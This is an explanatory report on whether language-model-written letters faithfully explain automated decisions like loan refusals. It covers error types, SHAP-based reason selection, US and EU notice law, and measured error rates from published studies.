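# Faithfulness of language-model explanations of automated decisions: invented reasons, omissions and the checks that catch them

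## What does it mean for an explanation of an automated decision to be faithful?

Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use software to make individual decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or admit a student. The software may be a set of hand-written rules, a scorecard that adds up points, or a machine-learning model trained on past cases. The person affected usually wants to know the reasons for the decision, and often has a legal right to them. The software's output tends to be a table of codes and numbers, so developers have started using large language models, the type of system behind chatbots, to turn it into a letter in ordinary prose. The language model puts the decision into words but has no part in making it. Its explanation is faithful when it states the real outcome and the real reasons for it.

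"Real" here can mean either what the software's records contain or what the software did. A letter can describe the records accurately and still be wrong about what the software did.

### From the decision to the letter

The decision function is the rule set, scorecard or trained model that takes in the facts of a case and produces an outcome. Another program then compiles the decision record, which contains the outcome, the reasons, the values behind them and any statement the letter must include. The language model receives this record with instructions and writes the text. A validator, meaning any automatic check on the finished text, may compare the text with the record and block the text or send it back. The reader receives only the text.

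In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) ran such a pipeline on four public datasets, including one of loan applications from 1970s Germany. A trained model classified each case. The language model's prompt then contained a description of the data, the applicant's values next to the typical values of accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the three inputs that most affected the prediction, and rules on content and style. One of the resulting letters states that the applicant's 48-month loan is far longer than the 18 months or so usual among approved applicants, that the checking-account balance was the second factor, and that the credit history had helped.

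To score the letters, the researchers had a different language model, which had not seen the record, extract the claims from the text, and then compared those claims with the record. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same comparison for validation. One component reports every input whose stated rank, direction or value differs from the record, and a second looks up the correct entries and writes feedback.

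### Matching the record

A fictitious loan application will serve as the example throughout. Its decision record reads:

- Outcome: loan denied
- Reason 1: debt-to-income ratio 46%, limit 40%
- Reason 2: 8 months in current job, minimum 12
- Not a reason: credit history, no missed payments
- Required sentence: "You have the right to a review within 30 days."

The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a person's income that goes to debt payments. A letter that is faithful to this record could run as follows:

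> We have denied your loan application. The main reason is your debt-to-income ratio, which is 46%; our limit is 40%. The second is that you have been in your current job for 8 months, and we require at least 12. Your credit history shows no missed payments and was not a reason for our decision. You have the right to a review within 30 days.

The last sentence is copied verbatim because a paraphrase could change its meaning. "You must ask for a review within 30 days" and "we will complete a review within 30 days" are both natural paraphrases, but they set deadlines for different people.

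Here is how the same letter could go wrong:

| Error | Faulty text | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reason | "You have also applied for several other loans recently." | Nothing about other applications |
| Omission | "We have denied your loan because your debt-to-income ratio is 46% and our limit is 40%." (The letter ends here.) | A second reason and a right to a review |
| Contradiction of the outcome | "We are pleased to offer you this loan." | Loan denied |
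| Sign error | "Your credit history also counted against you." | No missed payments; not a reason |
| Wrong number | "Your debt-to-income ratio of 46% is above our limit of 45%." | A limit of 40% |
| Wrong order of importance | "The main reason is your short time in your current job." | Debt-to-income ratio first |

An applicant who believes the 45% limit may pay off debt until the ratio is 44%, apply again, and be denied again. The omission adds no false statement to the letter, so it can be found only by starting from the record and looking for what the letter leaves out, not by checking the letter sentence by sentence. The invented reason doesn't contradict any single entry in the record, and is an error only because the record's list of reasons is complete. These types of error also overlap, since the sign error gives the applicant a reason that the record expressly rules out.

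All of this happens with real models. For one dataset of student results, Van den Bulck and colleagues left students' health out of the trained model and told the language models so. Some of the explanations still cited a student's poor health, saying it "can significantly affect your ability to focus". In a dataset on staff turnover, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, yet gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, mostly presented it as a weakness. It also changed facts, telling employees who had outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers".

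A published score depends on how researchers count these errors. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) proposed three measures that later work adopted: the shares of values, signs and ranks that the text gets right. Each measure covers only what the text mentions. If a letter gives the debt-to-income ratio correctly but leaves out the job, its value accuracy is one out of one, or 100%. The calculation also excludes any factor that is not among the trained model's inputs, so inventing one does not lower the score. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore report completeness separately, as the share of the three main inputs that appear in the text.

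None of the three measures covers suggestions about why a factor might matter. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instruct the language model to add a short suggestion of this kind for each factor. They call these additions assumptions and assess them separately from faithfulness. "A high ratio leaves less room for new payments" is a harmless explanation of reason 1, but "A high ratio suggests that you have trouble managing money" is a new claim about the person, which many applicants would take for a reason. The difference is not always clear, and a prompt that asks for such suggestions makes new claims more likely.

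### Matching the decision function

Now suppose the lender's software had first run a fraud check, which alone stopped the application, and the record-keeping program had then filled in reasons from the credit rules. The letter above would still match its record in every detail, but it would be wrong about why the applicant did not get the loan. Comparing letters with records cannot reveal this error, because the record itself contains the wrong reasons. Someone has to examine the decision function, for instance by rerunning it with the ratio at 40% and the job at 12 months to see whether the outcome changes.

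When a program applies rules, keeping an accurate record is mostly a matter of carefully logging which rules the case failed. A trained model has no such list, so its developers have to estimate what drove each prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the usual tool for this. Suppose a trained model had handled the loan application by predicting the probability that the borrower will default. Its average prediction, called the base value, is 0.20, and its prediction for this applicant is 0.50. SHAP divides the difference among the inputs: +0.26 for the debt-to-income ratio, +0.11 for the short time in the job, and −0.07 for the clean credit history. Adding these to the base value gives exactly the model's prediction, since 0.20 + 0.26 + 0.11 − 0.07 = 0.50. Inputs with a plus sign raised the predicted probability of default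 and so hurt the applicant, while those with a minus sign lowered it and helped.

The method calculates these numbers by adding the inputs one at a time and recording how much the expected prediction changes. The change often depends on the order. Suppose the expected prediction is 0.20 with no inputs known, 0.40 with only the debt ratio known, 0.25 with only the job known, and 0.57 with both. The debt ratio then adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.32 if it comes second, and its SHAP value is the average over all orders, 0.26. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing up a prediction meets three conditions: the parts sum to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

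That proof does not guarantee that every SHAP table describes its model accurately. Exact values are hard to compute, and a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, which income, debt and time in a job are not. Even an exact value is easy to misread. The 0.11 for time in the job is an average over orders, measured from the model's expected output without that input. It is not the effect of four more months in the job for this applicant. So if the lender refuses anyone above 0.40, subtracting 0.11 from the applicant's score to get 0.39 does not show that a longer time in the job would have been enough for approval.

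The literature uses "faithfulness" for both comparisons, which causes much confusion. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which concerns the decision function. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measure how well a text matches its SHAP table, and state that the result carries over to the model only if the table is itself faithful. An explanation can therefore score high in a study of the second kind even if the record misdescribes the decision.

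In *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) describe a hypothetical film service that recommends *The Bourne Identity* and explains that it is a spy film like others the user enjoys. The statement about the film is true, but the software chose it only because users with similar tastes had liked it.

A structured record between a system's log and the explanation lets an auditor check each step separately. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) build such a record for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They first turn the log of an agent's actions into a report in which every positive entry points to a place in the log, and then generate prose from the report. An auditor can compare the report with the log and the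 prose with the report, but these checks can't establish anything that the log doesn't record.

The two comparisons also call for different standards. Whether a letter correctly reports the record's figure of 46% is a yes-or-no question. An account of a complex model is always an approximation that loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it will almost always fail a strict test of faithfulness. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for its intended use.

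### Why a convincing letter can hide its errors

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating it from faithfulness. In one of their examples, which is close to the letter-writing pipeline, a separate component trained on written explanations produces a text about another model's decision. The text will tend to sound right, but it isn't guaranteed to be. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes this tendency to training, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and then from human raters, who reward coherent answers. The paper is about models that explain their own answers, but the pressure towards plausible wording also applies to a model that explains a decision from a record in its prompt.

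A faithful explanation can sound wrong. In the German loan data, having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history labelled "critical" moved the trained model towards approval. A faithful letter to a rejected applicant with a critical credit history would have to say that this history had helped. gpt-4o-mini never described these three effects correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such an error a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the record. The error misstates the reason and also hides how odd it is. An odd reason may point to a fault in the decision function, so the applicant or an auditor would want to see it.

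The applicant in the fictitious case can check only part of the letter herself. She knows how long she has held her job and that she has never missed a payment, so she may well object to the sign error. She does not know the lender's limit, the order of the reasons, or whether the letter leaves one out. If she applied for other loans last month, the invented reason will look credible.

Experiments with readers give some support to this worry, though none of those below tested recipients of decision letters. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study by Martens and colleagues in which general users found narratives more convincing than the bare SHAP output in 93% of cases. The narratives also improved users' understanding of the model, so they are useful when accurate. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), participants tended to trust a language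 model's response whatever type of explanation came with it. False explanations reduced trust when participants could rank several responses side by side, but a rejected applicant gets only one letter and can't make that comparison.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science problems too hard for them to solve, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66% when a text argued for the answer. The researchers conclude that such explanations persuade without informing. Their results table is more favourable to the explanations. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong ones rose only from about 54% to 58%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 25 people per condition. However, the text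 did not help people reject wrong answers, which is what matters when a letter is faulty.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on loan decisions with 306 participants. They relied too heavily on the AI system's advice, and more so when a language model presented the explanations. However, they were playing the lender and could see the applicant's file.

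The most direct evidence on error types comes from Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, who planted single errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people whether it contained a mistake. Readers flagged 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with a fabricated detail and 39% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the texts with no error, so they detected fewer omissions than the 39% suggests. They were less likely to notice errors when the tone was confident. These readers could see the picture and description that the text was about, roughly like an applicant who has the decision record as well as the explanation.

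## Which reasons must a decision notice state, and how are they chosen?

Whether a letter omits something depends on what it had to contain. In the fictitious loan case, the decision record specified that the letter had to give two reasons and one sentence about a review. For a real lender, the law prescribes part of the content, and software usually selects the reasons before a language model receives the case.

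### What US credit law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race, sex or age. Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues to implement the Act, requires a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the notice to include the action taken, the lender's name and address, a passage on discrimination that closely follows a model text, and the name of the agency that oversees the lender. The notice must also give either the specific reasons or an explanation of how to request them within 60 days. A lender can therefore lawfully send a notice without reasons, but if it gives reasons, it must not leave out a principal one.

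The notice must state specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives the details. Lenders have a strong incentive to follow it because good-faith compliance protects them from civil liability, as the introduction to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* explains.

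The commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the notice may give only factors scored in that system and must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile". A notice that gave poor credit history as a reason would break the accuracy rule if that history had raised the applicant's score, however sensible the reason sounded.

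A lender that combines a scoring system with a human assessment must take its reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If one factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor. Under the same accuracy rule, if a fraud check alone stopped the application, as in the earlier example, the lender could not give the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, because it never considered the ratio.

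The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender with six factors of similar weight must therefore decide which ones count as principal reasons, since it may not omit a principal reason and a list of six would probably be too long to help. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal reason" well.

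The law requires less detail about each reason than a language model usually writes. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is a sufficient reason. "You have been in your job for 8 months and we require 12" is more useful to the applicant, but it adds two numbers and the direction of the factor's effect, and the language model can get each of them wrong.

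Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, and disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons. If a decision record contains both the score factors and the lender's reasons without clear labels, a language model may present a score factor as one of the lender's reasons.

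### The withdrawn guidance on AI

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons also covers decisions made by complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons were inaccurate or too general. When it announced the second circular, it stressed that AI had no special exemption.

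The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with many other guidance documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and says the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviews them. The withdrawal did not change the regulation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that the statute and the official commentary on notices also remained in place. A 2026 rule removed the effects test, which concerns practices with discriminatory results, but did not change the notification requirements. A lender that uses a trained model must still give specific and accurate reasons.

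### What EU law requires

In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in Case C-203/22 (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

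Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 also lets people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include systems for credit scoring of individuals, ask for an explanation. It must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Neither article prescribes a number of reasons or a method for choosing them. But the court's interest in how different data would change the result goes beyond the US rules, under which stating only "length of employment" is sufficient.

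### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. To choose reasons, the software compares the applicant's points for each factor with a benchmark, ranks the factors by how far the applicant falls short, and takes the top few. This is called top-k ranking, where k is the number of reasons in the notice. Each factor has a reason code, a short label that the software uses to look up a phrase such as "length of employment".

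The commentary accepts two benchmarks: the average points of applicants who reached or just exceeded the passing score, and the average points of all applicants. A lender may also use any other method with substantially similar results to either. Suppose the fictitious lender used a scorecard with a passing score of 100, and the applicant scored 77:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the passing score | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
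|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 15 | 30 | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 20 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Savings | 10 | 22 | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| Credit history | 40 | 30 | −10 | 28 | −12 |
| Total | 77 | 102 | 25 | 93 | 16 |

A notice with two reasons would name the debt-to-income ratio and savings if the lender compared her with applicants near the passing score, but time in the job and the debt-to-income ratio if it compared her with everyone. The commentary permits both methods. With three reasons, both notices would list the same factors, but on a scorecard with a dozen factors the two methods could give different reasons wherever the list was cut off.

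Barocas and colleagues observe that neither benchmark uses the decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. The methods identify the factors on which an applicant differs most from other people, which may not be the ones that could most easily have won her approval. The researchers also doubt whether firms use these methods.

### Choosing reasons from a trained model

In a trained model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there may be no separate points to compare. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for such models, Baseline Shapley, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. It measures each input's contribution relative to a reference applicant whom the model would approve, rather than relative to the model's average prediction, as SHAP does. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent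 application for the method.

Take a model with two factors. Let D₁ and D₂ be the refused applicant's values, A₁ and A₂ the approved reference applicant's values, and f the model's output. The contribution of factor 1 is then:

E₁ = ½ [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½ [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]

The software switches factor 1 from the refused applicant's value to the approved applicant's value, once with factor 2 at its refused value and once with it at its approved value, and averages the two changes in the model's output. With more factors, it averages over every order in which they can be switched, as SHAP does, and the contributions add up to the difference in output between the two applicants. Nair and colleagues recommend measuring contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default, because lenders typically fit their models on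 that scale.

They tested the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, with ten factors and a rule to refuse anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25%. The reference applicant had the 75th-percentile value for each factor and a predicted probability of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a predicted probability of 29.4%. The age of the credit history accounted for about 60% of the difference between the two applicants' probabilities, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 31%.

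This applicant was refused for being only 0.22 above the threshold in log-odds, but the method divided up a difference of 3.24. The percentages therefore mostly describe how she differs from an excellent applicant, and only in small part why she was refused instead of narrowly approved. Nair and colleagues also discuss using the nearest point on the decision boundary as the reference, which would show the smallest changes she needed. However, the boundary is an estimate, and a reference that changes with each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

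Grouping related factors can also change which reasons a notice states. For a second refused applicant, at 85.8%, three overlapping measures of late payment accounted for 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference, and the age of the credit history for 26.5%. A notice with two reasons would have named only measures of late payment. When the researchers merged the ten factors into five groups, late payments accounted for 75.7% and the age of the credit history for 30.2%, so the same notice would have named both. (The percentages total more than 100 because the balance counted slightly in the applicant's favour.) Another reason to group closely related factors is that switching them one at a time creates combinations that hardly any real applicant has, and the model is unreliable for those combinations.

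Odd reasons can also come from the credit model. Nair and colleagues constrained their credit model so that, for example, predicted risk could never rise as the credit history got longer. On their simulated test data, the constrained model predicted defaults slightly better than an unconstrained one. A lender that uses such constraints has fewer odd reasons to explain, so the language model has fewer chances to replace them with plausible but false ones.

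### When two methods name different reasons

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally. A rival method changes one factor at a time to the reference value and records how far the log-odds fall:

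| Factor | Baseline Shapley | Fall when only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If a notice states two reasons, Baseline Shapley selects late payments and credit inquiries, while the rival method selects the short credit history and high credit use. The lists don't overlap, though both methods describe the same model correctly. If the credit use figure were a reporting error, an applicant who received the Shapley notice would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than fixing either of the listed factors.

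Changing one factor at a time doesn't always work. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method assigns zero to both factors and the notice could omit them. Baseline Shapley would assign half of the penalty to each factor. The fictitious applicant's record is similar because she failed two limits, and either failure alone would have led to a refusal.

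Barocas and colleagues trace such conflicts to a difference in purpose. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change that would have reversed the decision, which helps a person who wants to apply again. A principal-reason explanation gives the factors that dominated the decision, and an applicant may be owed that information whether or not she can change them. If she hears only about the easiest change, she might never learn that another factor counted heavily against her. Lenders choose the method, which gives them considerable power over what applicants find out, and they could use that power in their own interest.

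Even useful advice about one factor may fail because acting on it makes another factor worse. Barocas and colleagues use income and length of employment as their example. The fictitious applicant's letter correctly gave both her debt-to-income ratio and her time in her current job as reasons. If she lowers the ratio by taking a better-paid job, her time in the current job drops from 8 months to zero.

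### Why measuring faithfulness does not settle the choice

Shanklin and colleagues show why we may not be able to choose between lists of reasons by computing which is more faithful to the decision function. They examine several published criteria, including three that test an explanation by removing inputs and observing the model's score, which is its support for the outcome. Infidelity measures how badly the explanation's numbers predict the resulting changes in the score. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the explanation's top inputs remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those inputs are removed.

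The researchers constructed a model with four inputs and a score of 20, and compared three explanations of the same output:

| Top two inputs in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score lost when only these two remain (lower is better) | Score lost without these two (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

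Each explanation is best on one criterion. The explanation that ranks inputs 1 and 2 highest perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, yet those two inputs alone produce a score of only 1. Each pair of criteria ranks at least two of the explanations in opposite orders. This proves that reversals can happen even in a model where adding an input never lowers the score, but it doesn't show how often they happen in real credit models.

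Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria give different results because they test different claims. "These two factors were the main reasons" could mean that the decision depended on them, that they were enough to produce it, or that they contributed the most to the difference between the applicant and an approved one. An auditor therefore has to establish what the explanation is supposed to mean before choosing a test.

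The purpose of adverse action notices narrows the choice of reference applicant. US lawmakers believed that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that applicants could improve or correct mistakes. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference applicant should reflect the standard for approval and preferably be close to the decision boundary. On that view, the 1.6% reference in the Wells Fargo demonstration is a poor choice, although the method allows a better one.

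The argument is reasonable but not legally conclusive. The commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, which has no direct connection to the standard for approval. The point by Barocas and colleagues about factors that count heavily against an applicant is another reason not to concentrate only on near misses. Shanklin and colleagues find that the purpose does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Splitting a joint effect between the factors avoids counting it twice, while giving each factor the full effect draws attention to changes that would help.

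### Checking the record itself

All these choices come before the language model writes anything. In the four-factor example, suppose the decision record lists late payments and credit inquiries. If the language model added high credit use, a validator would be right to flag it as an invented reason, even though that factor could have made more difference to the decision than either of the two listed. Checking the text against the record can catch such additions, but it cannot correct a record that lists the wrong reasons.

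An auditor could catch a mistake like the one in the fraud-check example by checking a log of which component refused the application. A questionable choice of selection method is harder to spot. For that, the auditor needs to know which reference applicant the lender used, how it grouped and ranked the factors, and where it cut off the list. The auditor can then rerun the model with another reference applicant, or with one factor changed, and see whether the same reasons still rank highest.

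## How often do models misstate a decision they have been given?

A language model can misstate a decision even when its prompt contains a correct record of it. In most studies that count these errors, the record is a set of SHAP values from a trained model. Researchers have a language model turn the values into prose and then compare the two. The two most detailed studies come from one group at the University of Antwerp, so the main figures share a scoring method and a similar style of prompt.

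### Scoring a letter

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues published the scoring method in December 2024. One language model writes a text from a SHAP table. A second one, the extractor, receives the text and a list of the trained model's inputs, but not the SHAP values. For every input that the text mentions, the extractor notes the stated value, the sign (whether the input pushed the prediction up or down) and the rank (its place in the order of importance). A simple program then compares these entries with the table and calculates an accuracy for values, another for signs and another for ranks, each with the same formula:

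A = Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*) / (n − m)

Here xⱼ is the text's entry for input j, and xⱼ* is the correct entry. δ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The text mentions n inputs but gives no entry of that kind for m of them, so the sum skips those.

The fictitious loan applicant's case, in the version with a trained model, can serve as an example. Her SHAP values were +0.26 for the debt-to-income ratio, +0.11 for the short time in her job and −0.07 for her clean credit history, and a plus sign meant that the input hurt her. Suppose the language model writes:

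> We have denied your loan application, mainly because you have been in your current job for only 8 months. Your debt-to-income ratio, credit history and recent applications to other lenders also counted against you.

The extractor would find these entries:

| Input | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 8 months (correct) | Hurt (correct) | 1 (should be 2) |
| Debt-to-income ratio | None given | Hurt (correct) | 2 (should be 1) |
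| Credit history | None given | Hurt (should be helped) | 3 (correct) |

The letter mentions three inputs but gives a value for only one, so its value accuracy is 1 / (3 − 2), or 100%. Its sign accuracy is 2/3, or 67%. Its rank accuracy is 1/3, or 33%, because swapping two inputs puts both in the wrong place. The invented applications to other lenders do not lower any score.

### The first results

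Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested the method on 60 predictions, 20 each about football matches, German loans and Portuguese students. They ran four leading models of the time, including gpt-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four times each. Sign accuracy ranged from 96% to almost 100%, value accuracy from 96% to 100%, and rank accuracy from 82% to 98%. Members of the research team also wrote texts for the same 60 predictions. Their texts scored 97% on signs and 93–95% on values, no better than the models. On ranks they scored 94–97%, which only gpt-4o matched.

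The models needed detailed instructions to do this well. With the same data but only a brief description of the task, sign accuracy fell to 77–92% and rank accuracy to 64–80%. Part of the drop may come from texts that left a sign or rank unclear, since these can also lose points.

The models also did far worse when the record looked implausible. The researchers reversed the order of the inputs and every sign in the SHAP tables, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to lower a team's chance of winning an award. A faithful text would have repeated the reversed signs, but the models gave the original, sensible direction for 15–31% of the inputs. With the real tables, they had got at most 4% of the signs wrong. In the student data, they most often changed the direction for the number of classes that a student had failed in the past.

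Some of a real credit model's SHAP values may well look odd, though no real model would have them all pointing the wrong way. An average over mostly sensible records will understate how often a language model gets the odd ones wrong.

### Letters about 400 unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues came closer to real decision letters, because their texts address the person affected and explain a decision against them. They trained a model on each of four datasets and selected 100 people per dataset whom it had classified unfavourably: loan applicants predicted to be bad risks, employees predicted to quit, students predicted to fail the school year, and law school applicants predicted to fail the bar exam. Only the loan refusals reflect an established use of such predictions. The researchers invented the other consequences, which were no promotion for the employees, compulsory remedial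 classes for the students and rejection for the law school applicants.

Five language models each wrote letters of up to 250 words to all 400 people under three conditions. In the first, the prompt included protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, and stated that the trained model had not used them. In the second, the prompt left them out. In the third, the researchers changed one protected attribute, for example presenting a woman as a man, and kept everything else the same. These are the results for the first condition:

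| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct | Top three inputs mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |

All five models copied most values correctly and seldom left out one of the three main inputs. They differ most on signs. The percentages are per input, and each letter has three main inputs, so the share of letters with an error can be higher than the share of inputs with one. Sign accuracy for gpt-4.1 was 94.4%, which means that between 6% and 17% of its letters contain a sign error, depending on how often several errors fall in the same letter. At least 29% of gpt-4o-mini's letters contain one. Rank accuracy makes the letters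 look worse than they are, because 82% of the rank errors were the right three inputs in the wrong order, and each swap counts as two errors.

The letters also had to state the predicted probability. Only ministral-14b misstated it, in about one in ten of its letters to employees. The researchers did not separately score whether the letters gave the right decision, so the study has no error rate for that.

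### Favourable facts as reasons for refusal

In 86% of sign errors, the letter presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models, gpt-4o-mini and ministral-14b, did this with 51–59% of the helpful inputs, which is slightly worse than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. The small models' overall sign accuracy of 71–76% understates the problem because it also includes the inputs that did hurt the person, where errors were much rarer.

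In the German loan data, 43% of the sign errors concerned the three odd inputs described earlier, such as the "critical" credit history that had helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 got these inputs right 80–94% of the time, which is much better than gpt-4o-mini but still below Claude's 98% for the whole dataset.

US adverse action notices would probably contain fewer of these errors. Each record in the study lists the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, whether they raised or lowered the model's output. A lender that selects reasons by how far the applicant fell short would give the language model only factors that hurt her. The sign accuracies in the table therefore apply to letters that discuss both sides of a case, as many friendly and informative letters would.

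In the most extreme example, the work-experience error described earlier, gpt-4o-mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 letters. It wrote that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which is a reasonable belief about employees in general but the opposite of what the record contained.

Other errors arose because the main inputs did not explain the decision. For a third of the students, all three had pushed the prediction towards passing. The researchers set the limit for remedial classes at a 10% predicted probability of failing, so those inputs can bring a student's risk well below average and still leave it above the limit. The prompt nevertheless told the language model to explain the decision through the most important inputs. Mistral Large and ministral-14b presented strengths as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced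 challenges in the past". The prompt also contained the predicted probability and the limit, so a faithful letter could have explained that the student's main factors were good but the predicted risk was still over 10%.

The study gives no general rate for invented reasons, but it does give one for claims about students' health. When the prompt disclosed health, gpt-4o-mini mentioned it in 12 of the 43 letters to students in poorer health and in 1 of the 57 letters to the others. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the trained model had not used it. When the researchers changed good health to "bad" in the prompt, the share of those students' letters that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. Leaving health out of the prompt removed almost all such mentions.

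### Errors that the scores miss

A letter can score 100% on every measure and still mislead. Van den Bulck and colleagues reprint in full the Claude letter about the 48-month loan, which got all values, signs and ranks right. Its first sentence gives the applicant's risk as 70%, "well above the 25% threshold required for approval". She could easily think she needed at least 25% and had far exceeded it, when approval required a risk below 25%. None of the measures covers this kind of mistake.

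The same letter ends by suggesting that the applicant ask for a smaller loan, because the amount requested was nearly double the average among approved applicants. The loan amount was not one of the three main inputs. The suggestion is understandable, since the prompt included the applicant's whole profile and a request for advice on what to do next. But a reader may well take it for a fourth reason for the decision, and the record does not show whether a smaller loan would have helped.

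Some models often make additions of this kind. Mistral Large mentioned almost three extra inputs per letter to employees and students, while gpt-4.1 mentioned hardly any. The researchers counted these inputs and checked whether their values were correct, but did not separate those presented as reasons from those mentioned as background. Under this report's definition, an extra input presented as a reason is an invented reason, even if the fact is true.

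### Who receives the faulty letters

If a model misstates the effect of a particular fact, the error is more common in groups where more people share that fact. In the employee data, 53% of women had one to five years of work experience, compared with 26% of men. Because gpt-4o-mini nearly always reversed the effect of this input, it gave the correct sign for the most important factor in only 37% of women's cases, compared with 70% of men's. The gap was similar between employees aged 21–30 (34%) and older employees (67%).

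In the third prompt condition, the researchers presented young employees as older and left the rest of their data unchanged. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 32% compared with 34%, which shows that the model was not reacting to age itself. Removing age from the prompt would therefore not have fixed the problem.

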